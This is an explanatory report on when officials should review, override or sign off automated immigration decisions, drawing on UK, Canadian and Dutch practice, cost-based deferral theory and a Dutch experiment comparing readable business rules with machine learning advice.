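# Human intervention in automated government decisions: evidence from immigration services

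## How immigration decisions are automated and where officials step in

Automated decision-making in immigration is the use of software to do some or all of the work of deciding who may enter a country, who may stay and who must leave. It ranges from programs that copy names from a scanned form to systems that approve a travel authorisation without anyone opening the file. Much of it involves no artificial intelligence. Governments automate largely because of backlogs. The Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND), for example, has for some time received more applications than it can process. Officials, the public servants who review or decide cases, are usually still involved at some stage, and much of the dispute is about which stage that should be.

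Some requirements for a British family visa, in effect a residence permit, are easier to automate than others. A person who applies to join a spouse or partner in the UK must usually prove that the couple's combined income is at least £29,000 a year, according to the government's page *Financial requirements if you're applying as a partner or spouse*. Checking this means comparing two numbers. The couple's relationship must also be "genuine and subsisting", according to the Home Office's *Family life (as a partner or parent) and exceptional circumstances* (2025), and someone has to judge whether it is.

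This example combines British legal tests with software mostly from Canada and the Netherlands, whose governments publish descriptions of their tools. The Home Office may not use similar software on this route.

### Intake and triage

An application consists of a form and supporting documents such as payslips, bank statements, a passport and a marriage certificate. Optical character recognition turns print or handwriting into text that a computer can process, and robotic process automation copies entries from one system to another. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), lists both in *Uses of technology across the department*. The IND has a tool that recognises and classifies documents such as marriage certificates.

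None of these steps decides an application, but if the software reads £29,500 as £2,950 at intake, every later step uses the wrong figure. An official can check the figure against the payslip, or write to the applicant about a missing page. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, gives a similar example in which a misplaced comma produces a huge amount, software flags possible fraud, and a person quickly sees the typing error.

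The next step is triage, which sorts applications by complexity or risk before an official opens them. Canada sorts many of its applications this way. NL Times reported that the Dutch foreign ministry uses a tool for short-stay visas that advises officials to study an application "briefly" or "intensively". The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision* entry describes a classification model in use since 2017. The Home Office has also used an algorithm to help choose which proposed marriages to investigate as shams. Public Law Project's *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* raises the concern that this algorithm may single out some nationalities.

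Triage does not legally decide an application, but it may affect how closely officials examine it. Officials are expected to assess each file on its merits, whatever group it was sorted into. In an assessment of some of its own triage tools, IRCC (2023) relied on training and a user manual to keep the groupings from influencing officers' decisions. Whether such instructions work has to be tested empirically.

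### Eligibility: the income and the relationship

Software can check the income requirement by applying business rules, which are explicit if-then instructions that people write to apply law or policy to a case. If the combined income is at least £29,000, the requirement is met; if it is lower, the software goes on to the exemptions. Even a long rule can be applied without judgement. For example, someone who first applied as a partner before 11 April 2024 and is extending that visa needs £18,600, plus £3,800 for the first child who counts and £2,400 for each further one, up to a maximum of £29,000. An applicant with two such children therefore needs £24,800.

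The threshold does not apply if the sponsoring partner receives certain disability or carer's benefits. Instead, a caseworker considers whether the family has enough to house and support itself. A couple below the threshold may also qualify if refusal would breach their human rights. Software can detect a benefit payment, but deciding what is "enough" or what a human right requires takes judgement.

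Machine learning software infers a pattern from past cases and applies it to new ones, so nobody writes the rules. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) compare this approach with business rules, then test both on cases modelled on those of the IND, which has run a rule-based system since 2010. They say business rules typically go wrong when the people writing them misread the legislation or when a case arises that nobody coded for. Machine learning can inherit bias from its historical data and handles exceptions badly.

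The Home Office refers officials assessing a relationship to the evidence described in *Relationship with a partner (accessible)*, staff guidance written for other visa routes. No single document is compulsory, and the official weighs all the evidence together to decide whether the relationship is more likely than not to be genuine. A tenancy agreement counts for more than holiday photographs, but the photographs still count, and weak evidence alone is not a ground for refusal. If the couple live apart, the official looks for a reasonable explanation, such as work or caring for a relative, and can arrange an interview. If a data check suggests that the couple do not live together, the official must ask them about it before refusing. Committee testimony on openparliament.ca suggests that Canadian officers work in much the same way, assessing relationships mostly on paper and requesting an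 interview or documents if the paper evidence does not satisfy them.

Software does play a part in this. IRCC's *Advanced analytics to speed up processing of overseas family class* (2024) announced tools that approve eligibility in routine partner applications, using rules that officers wrote and rules that machine learning generated from past files. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, machine learning can estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. The past files record what earlier officers concluded about other couples, but contain no independent record of which marriages were real.

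### Readable models and explanations

A white-box model, such as the income rule, has steps from input to output that a person can read and check. With a black-box model, the user cannot read the steps because they are too complex or because someone withholds them.

A machine learning system can be easier to understand than a set of business rules. A short decision tree inferred from past cases is machine learning, and anyone can read it, while a few thousand interlocking business rules may be too complex for any official to follow. Transparency also depends on who can see the rules. IRCC describes its rules as if-then logic that its own reviewers can follow, and says that it uses no black-box technology to decide applications. But it keeps the rules internal to help prevent fraud, so they are a black box to a couple whose file the tool did not approve, and to their lawyer.

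An explanation is information given to the user about why the software produced a particular output. For a white-box model, it can be the model's own steps, which the official can check: combined income £28,200, required £29,000, requirement not met. For a black-box model, something else has to produce the explanation afterwards, such as a second program that changes the inputs one by one and records how the output changes. It might show that the short period of living together lowered the score most. Such an explanation may well be useful, but it only approximates how the model behaves around one case, so it can misdescribe the model in a way that the model's own steps cannot. A confidence score (say, 87% likely to qualify) gives the official a degree of certainty but no reason for the output.

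### From the security check to the appeal

The admissibility check determines whether the state has grounds, such as security concerns or a criminal record, to keep out a person who otherwise qualifies. British guidance calls this suitability. Software can search databases for this check. For example, the Dutch Algorithm Register describes a system that can compare applicants' fingerprints with those in a police system, the European asylum database and the European visa database. A match links the applicant to a record, but an official still has to work out what the record means for the application. In the Canadian partner route, an officer does this check, makes the final decision, and can overturn the software's approval of eligibility.

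At the decision itself, practice varies. Some Canadian systems issue approvals on their own, though only officers refuse; at the IND, staff always decide. Where officials decide, they often have discretion, which is a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes or to weigh an open-ended criterion. Weighing the evidence of a genuine relationship is discretion in this sense. So is the power, under the Home Office's guidance, to waive a required document that the applicant's country does not issue or that is permanently lost. Nobody has discretion over whether £28,200 is less than £29,000. (The Dutch Data Protection Authority's English text uses "discretion" to translate a Dutch phrase for human insight, such as empathy or experience. An official can have plenty of that and no legal power to act on it.)

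The decision can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful refusal turns away someone who qualifies, for example because the £2,950 was misread or a real marriage seemed poorly documented. A wrongful grant approves someone who does not qualify, such as a couple with a forged payslip or a staged relationship. The usual statistical terms, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous here because "positive" could mean an approved visa or a fraud alert.

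A refused applicant should then receive written reasons. The Home Office tells its officials to refuse if the couple have never met in person, and to include any other grounds in the notice. Software can fill in the failed income rule and its figures. The official should explain why the evidence of the relationship was not persuasive, and the IND's principles require the member of staff who decides to be able to explain how they reached the decision. These reasons are separate from the software's explanation of its output. If an official pastes that explanation into the refusal letter, the applicant learns why the software produced its output, which may not be a lawful ground for refusal.

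The last stage is the appeal, where the law allows one. Software can assemble the file and the log of what each tool did, and an official or a judge looks at the case afresh. Challenging the software itself may be harder. Verboeket and Van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, explain that under Dutch administrative law an authority's choice to use an algorithm is not an appealable decision. A couple who want to challenge the use of the system, and not just their refusal, have to go to the civil courts.

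### Four forms of intervention, and the empty signature

Referral happens before a decision, when the software sends a case to an official instead of completing it. This might happen if the couple's declared income conflicts with their income records. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses almost the same example, from welfare, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns against assuming that systems refer unusual cases automatically. Someone has to build the referral mechanism, and a case that the software gets wrong with high confidence may never trigger it.

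In a review, the official examines the software's recommendation before it takes effect. For example, if the software recommends a grant, the official reads the payslips and the evidence of the relationship, and may well agree. An override is a decision against the recommendation. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks organisations to state the power to override in the job's task description and to record every use of it.

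In reconsideration, an official reviews a decision after someone complains about it. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention after some fully automated decisions. Reconsideration reaches only those who complain. It can correct wrongful refusals but will almost never catch a wrongful grant, because people do not complain about receiving a visa they should have been refused.

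In a nominal sign-off, an official's name goes on an output that no one has examined. European guidelines, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority quotes, call such oversight a "token gesture", and the European Data Protection Supervisor cites the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that merely follow a system's lead. From outside, a nominal sign-off looks the same as a careful review that ends in agreement, so an override rate near zero could mean either that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped examining its outputs.

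They differ in whether the official has the authority to disagree, the time to examine the case, and information beyond what the software used. The Dutch regulator argues that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to consider anything further. The EDPS's checklist adds ways to test for these conditions, such as planting wrong outputs to see whether reviewers catch them.

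Even an official with authority and time may go along with a bad recommendation. Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite available information showing that it is wrong. For example, software might report an income of £31,000 and recommend a grant, while a letter in the same file shows that the job ended last month. An official who has the letter but approves the application because the screen shows the test as met is showing automation bias. IRCC and the EDPS use the term more loosely, for undue influence by a system or for accepting its output mainly because a system produced it. The narrower meaning is easier to test because it requires contrary information to have been available to the official.

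### Three questions and the evidence for them

Officials who recheck whether applicants meet the £29,000 income threshold have less time for couples whose relationships are hard to assess, so the first question is a practical one about when officials should supplement or override the software. The second is whether being able to read a model's logic helps officials decide better or only makes them feel better informed. The third is how a government can set a limit on automation that does not shift as queues grow.

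Researchers can derive in theory when referring cases to an official should reduce errors, but only by making assumptions about how accurate the official and the software are on each kind of case. Controlled experiments can measure some of these accuracy rates. Their great advantage is that the researcher knows the right answer to every case, but the participants are often not officials and nobody's visa depends on the result. Records from deployed systems involve real officials and real stakes, but they rarely show who truly qualified, especially among people the state refused. Government trials fall between experiments and deployment records, and the department running the trial usually has an interest in the outcome.

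Surveys of the public are mainly relevant to the third question, and they measure what people would accept, not what would be accurate. Laws and directives are most directly relevant to that question because they can forbid automated refusals. However, a law that requires human review does not show that anyone reads the file.

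## Theory: when a case should go to an official

### The reject option

The simplest theory of referral comes from pattern recognition, the engineering field behind machines that read characters and sort signals. A machine that must always answer will guess when the input is unclear, so it may be better to let it decline and leave the input to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives an optimal rule for declining and the relationship between the error rate and the rate of declining. In the version given in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, the machine should decline whenever the expected loss from its best answer is higher than the loss from declining.

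A visa department can reason the same way. Let p be the probability that an applicant qualifies, given everything the software can see. A wrongful grant costs G and a wrongful refusal costs R. Human review costs h, which covers the official's time, the applicant's wait and the mistakes the official will make. The department then has three options, with these average costs:

- granting automatically costs (1 − p)G
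- refusing automatically costs pR
- referring the case costs h

The choice depends on the probability p that the applicant qualifies, the loss G from a wrongful grant, the loss R from a wrongful refusal, and the loss h from referring the case to an official. The system should grant automatically when the expected loss from granting, (1 − p)G, is below h, which means p is above 1 − h/G. It should refuse automatically when the expected loss from refusing, pR, is below h, which means p is below h/R. It should refer all other cases to an official.

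Suppose G is 10, R is 40 and h is 1, so that one wrongful refusal is as bad as 40 ordinary reviews. If an applicant has a 95% chance of qualifying, granting automatically has an expected loss of 0.5, half that of a review. At 60%, the expected loss is 4 for granting and 24 for refusing. Both exceed the loss of 1 for a review, so an official should see the file. The table gives the thresholds for these values of G and R as h increases.

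| Cost of human review (h) | Grant automatically if p is above | Refuse automatically if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At h = 8 the thresholds meet, so no case goes to an official. In general, they meet when h reaches GR/(G + R). If every error has a loss of 1, this limit is 0.5. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives the same limit, because above it a random guess would have a lower expected loss than declining to predict.

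If officials are rushed and make more mistakes, h rises even if spending on human review does not, and the software's errors look better by comparison. In an invented batch of 1,000 partner applications, p is 0.97 for 700, 0.85 for 200 and 0.5 for 90. The last 10 couples fall short of the income threshold but have a 4% chance of qualifying through an exemption or on human rights grounds. With h = 1, the software grants the first 700 and officials review the other 300. With h = 2, the software grants 900 and refuses the last 10, leaving officials with 90. Expected wrongful grants by the software rise from 21 to 51.

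The thresholds are the best response to a given h, but that doesn't mean a department should accept that h. In this batch the total expected cost is 510 when h is 1 and 706 when h is 2, so the department should be willing to pay up to 196 to restore review to its earlier standard. Automating more is cheaper only if better review would cost more than that.

Refusals have the stricter threshold because R is larger than G. With h = 1, the department tolerates a 10% chance of error on an automatic grant but only 2.5% on an automatic refusal. If the values of R and G were swapped, grants would need a probability above 0.975 and refusals one below 0.1, which someone worried about security might want. The larger R seems right to many people for a partner visa, since a wrongful refusal keeps a family apart, but it isn't a mathematical result.

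### Learning where officials do better

A single value of h is a simplification, because an official can check a payslip in minutes but may need weeks to arrange an interview. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies from case to case. In this version, h is highest for the relationships that officials find hardest to judge, so the rule may leave some of them to software even though software judges them poorly too.

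Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that tries to estimate from data which cases a human would decide better than a model. One model makes predictions and a second, the rejector, decides whether the first model or the person handles each case. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the optimal rule for when all errors are equally serious and the time spent on cases is ignored. Under this rule, a case should go to the human if the human's chance of being right on similar cases is higher than the model's confidence in its own best answer. If the software is 80% confident and officials get 85% of similar cases right, an official should decide.

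The 85% is hard to know. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rejector minimises errors only if it can separate the cases where the human is better from all the others. The more specialised the human's expertise, the finer the distinctions the rejector has to make. At the extreme, the rejector would contain so much of the official's knowledge that the official might become unnecessary.

The problem is worse when the official can get information that the system doesn't have. Suppose the software decides correctly for 80% of couples who live apart, and half of those couples have also mailed letters that nobody has scanned. Officials are right 95% of the time with the letters and 60% without. They average 77.5%, so the rejector leaves all these cases to the software. Sending only the couples with letters to an official would raise accuracy from 80% to 87.5%, but the rejector can't identify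 those couples, and more training data of the same kind wouldn't help.

If an official reviewed every case and the department combined both judgements, the letters would count. That gives up most of the saving, of course. It also helps mainly when the two judgements rest on different information. In an experiment on photographs of skin lesions, Nalisnick and colleagues paired an image classifier with a second program that stood in for a human. When the stand-in knew only the patient's age and sex and where the lesion was, the combination worked best with the classifier whose probabilities were most reliable. When the stand-in saw the same image as the classifier, this stopped being true, and their theory attributes the problem to counting the same evidence twice. An official who rereads the form that the software has already read, and agrees with it, may be adding less than the department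 thinks. (Real officials could behave differently from a program, so this is suggestive at best.)

Most methods also assume that the same expert provides the training data and later handles the referrals, as *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out. Immigration departments, however, have many officials, and staff change over time. Collecting enough of an expert's judgements is also often too expensive. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) leaves learning from biased experts to future work. Even with a trained system, deferral does not always help. On two chest X-ray tasks in *Who Should Predict?* (2023), none of the methods tested beat the human alone, and the paper's own method sent every case to the human.

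### When overrides help

Referral determines which cases an official reviews. The official can still make a decision worse by rejecting a good recommendation from the software.

Let q be the probability that the software's advice is right, d the probability that officials catch wrong advice, and f the probability that they reject right advice. When a case has only two possible outcomes, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right answer. The final decision is then right with probability q(1 − f) + (1 − q)d. This is higher than q, the accuracy of the software alone, only when (1 − q)d exceeds qf.

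With q = 0.95 and d = 0.5, the software gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and officials correct 25 of them. If f is 0.05, officials also wrongly reject 47.5 of the 950 good recommendations, and accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.9275. If f is 0.02, they wrongly reject 19, and accuracy rises to 0.956. Officials are equally good at spotting bad recommendations in both cases, so whether they improve accuracy depends on how often they reject good ones. The break-even rate is about 2.6%.

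Overrides improve accuracy when more than half of them are correct. In the first case, 25 of 72.5 overrides are correct (34%), and in the second, 25 of 44 are (57%). A department could estimate this share by carefully rechecking a sample of overrides, which is easier than finding all the bad advice that officials accepted.

The more accurate the software is, the better officials must be at telling wrong advice from right. If q is the probability that the software's advice is right, overrides reduce errors only when officials are more than q/(1 − q) times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. That ratio is 4 when q is 0.8, 19 when q is 0.95 and 99 when q is 0.99. Overrides should therefore help most on referred files, where the software is less likely to be right.

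So far every error has counted the same. If errors are instead weighted by the earlier values of G and R, overriding a recommended refusal avoids a loss of 40 if the advice was wrong and causes a loss of 10 if it was right. At q = 0.95, overriding is then worthwhile if officials reject wrong advice more than 4.75 times as often as right advice. For a recommended grant, the two losses are swapped and the threshold is 76. Officials with d = 0.5 and f = 0.05 have a ratio of 10, so they should be allowed to override recommended refusals but not recommended grants, even though their overrides lower overall accuracy. Canada's practice of letting only officers refuse fits this result, though other values of G and R could give a different one.

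In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) say that a good explanation should help public servants detect unreliable predictions when deciding whether to accept or override them. In terms of the condition above, it should raise d without raising f by much. An explanation that makes officials suspicious of every prediction raises both, and one that merely reassures them lowers both.

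Their example of lead hazards also shows why accuracy can be the wrong measure. If 5% of homes contain lead and 30% of the homes a model flags do, the model finds lead far more often than random inspection would. An inspector who dismissed every flag would be right about 70% of the flagged homes but would find no lead. The same could happen with software that flags forged documents.

### What the thresholds assume

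A department has to estimate the numbers used in both the thresholds and the override condition, and some of them are unusually hard to estimate in immigration cases.

The estimate of p is reliable only if the model is calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the applicants who receive a score of 0.9 do qualify. If software gives a score of 0.92 to people of whom only 80% qualify, the expected cost of an automatic grant is 2, not the 0.8 that the score implies, and at h = 1 an official should have seen the file. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when a model estimates its confidence scores from data, as nearly all models do. They recommend choosing the threshold based on the errors the model makes in practice and their costs.

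Calibration on average isn't enough either. If 90% of all applicants qualify, software that gives everyone a score of 0.9 is calibrated on average but useless for choosing whom to refer. Less obviously, a score of 0.92 might cover two equally large groups, one in which 98% qualify and one in which 86% do. The score is correct on average, but in the second group an automatic grant costs 1.4, more than a review. Separate thresholds for each group can fix this, and Hendrickx and colleagues describe methods for setting them, but separate thresholds require more data. If the groups are nationalities, they may also be unlawful.

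Some cases are unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may be a poor guide for them. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where similar cases in the training data had different outcomes, from novelty, where the training data contains no similar cases. A decision tree can signal ambiguity but not novelty, because it holds no information about which kinds of case are common. Even a readable tree may therefore assign an unfamiliar kind of marriage certificate to one of its branches with high confidence. The remedy is a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data. Departments would need to keep the filter up to date because, as Amarasinghe and colleagues note, the circumstances behind policy data change over time.

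The hardest problem is probably the record of past decisions. Since it doesn't show which marriages were real, software trained on it estimates the probability that an earlier official would have approved the case, which isn't quite p. Suppose 90 of 100 similar couples qualified, but officials approved only 80 of those 90 and refused everyone else. The software would learn 0.8 rather than 0.9. It would still look perfectly calibrated when checked against the same files, and an official who overrode it to approve one of the ten who were wrongly refused would be marked as mistaken. Carefully investigating a fresh random sample of cases could avoid this problem, but it costs money and still leaves some marriages in doubt.

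Setting the costs G and R is a political judgement, and different people bear those costs. The department pays for the official's time, while the couple bears most of the cost of a wrongful refusal. A department that looked only at its own budget would set R too low. Publishing the thresholds would at least expose the judgement, because R/G equals the error tolerated on a grant divided by the error tolerated on a refusal. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.025, R/G is 0.1 divided by 0.025, or 4.

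Many public bodies set thresholds by capacity rather than cost. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a mental health team that could reach only 200 people at a time and a housing team that could inspect about 300 buildings a month. When capacity is fixed, the threshold changes with demand. Hendrickx and colleagues describe an alternative, automating as many cases as possible without exceeding a maximum error rate. This could suit a government that wants a stable limit, because the cap doesn't depend on h or the length of the queue. However, the government must know the true error rate, and for refusals the problem of past decisions arises again.

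### Rules, standards and the individual case

The other main argument for human involvement rests on the distinction lawyers draw between a rule, which fixes the answer in advance, and a standard, which leaves part of the answer to whoever decides the case. The £29,000 income threshold is a rule, and the requirement that a relationship be "genuine and subsisting" is a standard. Before software can apply a standard, programmers have to turn it into rules or a model has to infer a pattern from earlier decisions. Either way, someone narrows a question the law left open, possibly without noticing and usually without the public consultation that a formal change of policy would involve. Policymakers may also be tempted to write simpler policy because it is easier to code.

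*The Automated Administrative State*, a law article first drafted in 2020, goes further and ties the issue to why agencies exist. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can adapt, so an agency that hands its judgement to software gives up part of its claim to that power. The article accepts tools that strengthen an agency's expertise and ability to adapt, which would presumably include a program that reads payslips and frees officials to interview couples.

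Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. If he is right, better data won't remove the need for human judgement, because even an accurate score describes a group of similar cases. A score of 0.93, for example, means that about 93 of every 100 similar couples qualify.

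Officials generalise too. Someone who has read 5,000 partner applications will compare the next one with them, consciously or not. This weakens the claim that officials deliver individual justice in practice, but perhaps not the claim that they can. An official can notice a fact that did not matter in any earlier case and ask the couple about it, whereas a model trained on earlier cases cannot give that fact its proper weight.

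One argument for automation is that human discretion can work poorly. Two officials may decide the same file differently, and either may be tired or prejudiced. Software treats identical files identically, and a correction to its code applies to every later case with almost no extra work. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, adds that machine learning often makes fewer errors overall than people do on tasks that both can do. He cites work by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes suggesting that a model could cut repeat offending from 20% to 10% among people released after domestic violence charges. This evidence doesn't carry over easily to immigration, because researchers can later observe, at least in part, whether someone reoffends, but they usually can't observe whether a refused couple's marriage was genuine.

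Huq also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. Going before an official who judges you in a few minutes can be humiliating, and the official may dislike you. He considers several possible foundations for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy, participation and individual treatment, and finds none sufficient. He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. He limits this right to high-volume decisions with enough historical data for good predictions, and accepts that a person may rightly object to a machine deciding a question of causation or values.

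He also considers the other side, retelling data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious person looked into it. Even a well-calibrated system gets some individuals wrong, so nobody could have enforced a right to good calibration on her behalf with only her own file, and she needed someone to look at her case.

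### Where the two arguments conflict

The arguments hardly conflict for easy approvals. If a couple has a long marriage, three children and a p of 0.995, automatic approval costs 0.05, compared with 1 for a review. Someone who believes in individual justice might object in principle, but the couple has little reason to complain because it received everything it asked for.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions about refusals. If p is 0.01, refusing automatically costs 0.4 and the argument from costs favours it. Under the argument from discretion, every couple is entitled to have someone consider its circumstances, including the 99 in 100 that do not qualify. A supporter of the cost approach can accommodate this by raising R until the threshold for automatic refusal is practically zero, but the calculation then has little effect on the decision, and a flat ban would be simpler. Some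 statutes impose one by barring automation wherever the law leaves discretion, although this does not ensure that the required official does any real checking.

With some kinds of discretion, p may not exist. When an official may lawfully waive a missing document or decline to, no correct answer exists before the official decides. Factual questions, such as whether a couple has £29,000 or whether a marriage is real, have a correct answer even if nobody can prove it. Software can predict what officials usually do, but it can't be right or wrong about what a particular official should do with this discretion. Terms such as "wrongful refusal" and "wrong advice" therefore lose their meaning, and neither the thresholds nor the override condition applies. Officials can still exercise the power badly, for instance by ignoring a relevant fact, and a court can review that kind of failure.

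The two arguments also lead to different conclusions about a backlog. Suppose the queue grows and h rises from 1 to 2. Automatically refusing the 10 couples below the income threshold, each with a 4% chance of qualifying, now costs less than referring them, so the software refuses them even though their applications have not changed. On the argument from costs, this is a sensible use of scarce officials, at least until the department can hire more. The argument from discretion implies that it is a mistake, because what those couples are owed does not depend on the length of the queue.

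## The Dutch experiment comparing readable rules with machine learning

Janssen and colleagues ran an experiment on how people respond to right and wrong advice from software in Dutch immigration cases. Participants decided asylum and residence applications with no software, with business rules they could read, or with a machine learning recommendation whose logic they couldn't see. They made the fewest mistakes with the rules, and the researchers advise governments that already have rule systems to be reluctant to replace them. But the rules and the machine learning differed in more than readability, and the statistical evidence that participants did better with one than the other is fairly weak.

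### The immigration service's rule system

The researchers chose the IND because it had long experimented with automation and publishes a lot about its procedures. Hoeffnagel (2009), in *TOTALE VRIJHEID*, interviewed Simone Dobbelaar, who helped design the IND's rule system, INDiGO. The system was meant to separate the "know" from the "flow", so that staff could change a rule for deciding applications without rebuilding the whole work process. According to *Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Office*, a success story told from the service's perspective, policymakers maintain some 65,000 rules themselves and can adapt them to a new law in three days, down from nine months.

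Dobbelaar did not expect the rules to settle every case. In her view, immigration involves too many exceptions, and too much national and international law that needs interpreting, for anyone to write all the rules beforehand. Each application starts with the minimum rules and checks that the law requires, and an applicant who clearly meets them gets a quick decision. If something seems wrong, the official can add steps.

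Janssen and colleagues say that the IND's automated decision-making system went into operation in 2010. But according to KPMG's *Audit INDiGO* (2011), only the digital case file went live early that year, and unpredictable outages followed. *Voortgang verbeteringen Immigratie- en Naturalisatiedienst* (2013), by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), says that the IND began handling nearly all applications through INDiGO in June 2013. Even then, it was unclear whether the system would ever decide residence applications automatically. The IND now says that its fixed-rule algorithms help staff with administrative and repetitive tasks, and that it uses AI only for support. The machine learning in the experiment was therefore a hypothetical replacement for the IND's rules.

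The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch audit office, also describes a serious failure of the rule system. From mid-2011 to February 2013, INDiGO wrongly listed asylum seekers as removable in just under 300 cases, although they had appealed against their refusals. Entering an appeal did not update a person's residence status, and the system could change whether someone counted as removable without an official assessing the case. Readable rules do not protect people if nobody checks them when they produce errors. The faults emerged after the death of Alexander Dolmatov, an asylum seeker. In his case, staff also failed to connect the detention order with the appeal. The audit office suggested that the IND reconsider its plans for automatic decisions.

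### How the experiment worked

The researchers used public information about the IND to write cases as close to real ones as they could. The details included country of origin, age, profession, income, religion, political convictions and reasons for coming to the Netherlands. They used only cases in which nobody had contested the decision, so that each had a correct answer under the legislation. They then derived business rules from the cases and trained a machine learning model on them.

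The researchers also made both kinds of software produce errors. Some cases contained exceptions that the rules did not cover, or wording too ambiguous for the rules to be applied. Some rules did not suit the context. The machine learning model was trained partly on incorrect, skewed data and missed subtle differences between cases. The researchers also entered wrong input data, which produced errors ranging from obvious to complex. Half the advice from each kind of software was wrong, including both wrongful grants and wrongful refusals.

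Participants worked online. They received instructions and the relevant legislation, then decided 30 cases in random order. They had to grant or refuse each one and could not ask for a document or investigate further. Those using the rules saw a recommendation and could look up the rules and input data behind it. Those using machine learning saw a recommendation and a figure for its certainty, and could check the case themselves. Nobody told them how often the software was right, and they received no feedback along the way.

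Finishing all the decisions took between 20 and 75 minutes, or 40 seconds to two and a half minutes per case. Real decisions can take far more work. The Algemene Rekenkamer puts the average cost of an asylum application in 2011 at €5,001, compared with €650 for an ordinary residence application.

Most participants were students on master's programmes that prepare people for government work, because the researchers could not recruit enough officials at the IND. The researchers also tested a few civil servants from a large administrative organisation. They saw no reason to think the civil servants' results differed from the students', but had tested too few civil servants to establish this statistically.

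### The scores

The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30, and the variance, which measures how widely participants' scores were spread.

| | No software | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all participants | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |
| Average, inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Average, experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| Variance, all participants | 15.69 | 9.04 | 8.30 |
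| Variance, inexperienced | 14.92 | 7.43 | 6.37 |
| Variance, experienced | 8.72 | 6.21 | 6.34 |

A participant who blindly followed the advice would have made 15 mistakes. On average, participants made 5.35 mistakes using machine learning, 4.2 using rules and 6.8 without software.

Janssen and colleagues conclude from the lower variances that software made decisions more consistent, and that rules are best for consistency. The first claim is plausible in one sense, because inexperienced participants' scores were much closer together when they had software. But two people can both score 25 while making mistakes on entirely different applications, and an applicant cares whether another official would have decided the same file differently. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because the overall variances for rules and machine learning are close, and among experienced participants the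 variance was slightly lower with machine learning.

### Why did bad advice go with better scores?

Advice that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no more accurate than a coin toss, but it can still help people who know when to ignore it. Suppose 20 of the 30 cases are easy and 10 are hard. Without software, someone gets 19 of the easy cases right and guesses 5 of the hard ones correctly, for a total of 24. The software is right on 8 of the hard cases but only 7 of the easy ones, so half its advice is wrong. Someone who ignores it on the easy cases and follows it on the hard ones gets 27 right. Something similar may have happened in the experiment, since some of the planted errors were obvious. Scores for each case would help settle this, but the paper gives only totals.

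The rules may also have worked as a checklist. If a rule shows that the decision depends on income, and shows the income figure used, a participant learns what to check even when the recommendation is wrong. This can't explain the better scores with machine learning, which came without rules. In those cases, a low certainty figure may have drawn attention to difficult cases, or participants may have looked again when a recommendation clashed with their first impression. Participants may also have spent longer on cases when they had software. The researchers did not measure time, but had the impression that it differed between the types of software.

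Another possible explanation is that the groups differed from the start. Janssen and colleagues call their study a quasi-experiment, and they describe randomising the order of the decisions but not the assignment of people to types of support. Several people dropped out, some because the task took too long and some because they disliked having to decide without investigating. If weaker participants were more likely to quit when they also had to read the software's output, the remaining scores would make the software look more helpful than it was. Janssen and colleagues do not report how many people left each group.

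### What the totals leave out

The researchers say that participants found more mistakes in the rules' advice than in the machine learning advice. They infer this from the higher total score, but the published totals don't separate points lost by accepting wrong advice from points lost by rejecting right advice.

As before, d is the share of wrong advice that people catch and f is the share of right advice that they reject. When half the advice is wrong, accuracy is (1 − f + d)/2. Accuracy with the rules was 86%, so d − f was 0.72. Participants may have caught 72% of the wrong advice and rejected none of the right advice, or they may have caught all the wrong advice and rejected 28% of the right advice. With machine learning, d − f was about 0.64, so d could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1. Participants may therefore have caught more wrong advice with machine learning but also rejected more right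 advice.

This matters because software in real use should be right far more than half the time. Suppose a system gives correct advice in 95% of cases and its reviewers have the same d and f as the participants who used rules. If they caught 72% of the wrong advice and rejected no right advice, final accuracy would be 98.6%. If they caught all the wrong advice but rejected 28% of the right advice, it would fall to 73.4%. The experimental result is compatible with both outcomes.

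In practice, d and f would probably change too. People who see bad advice in every second case have good reason to stay alert, but an official who sees it once in 20 cases may get used to agreeing, and both rates would then fall. Janssen and colleagues accept that critics could call the experiment too simple and set up to produce wrong decisions. They argue that it still gives a good indication of what could happen under time pressure, though they describe no time limit.

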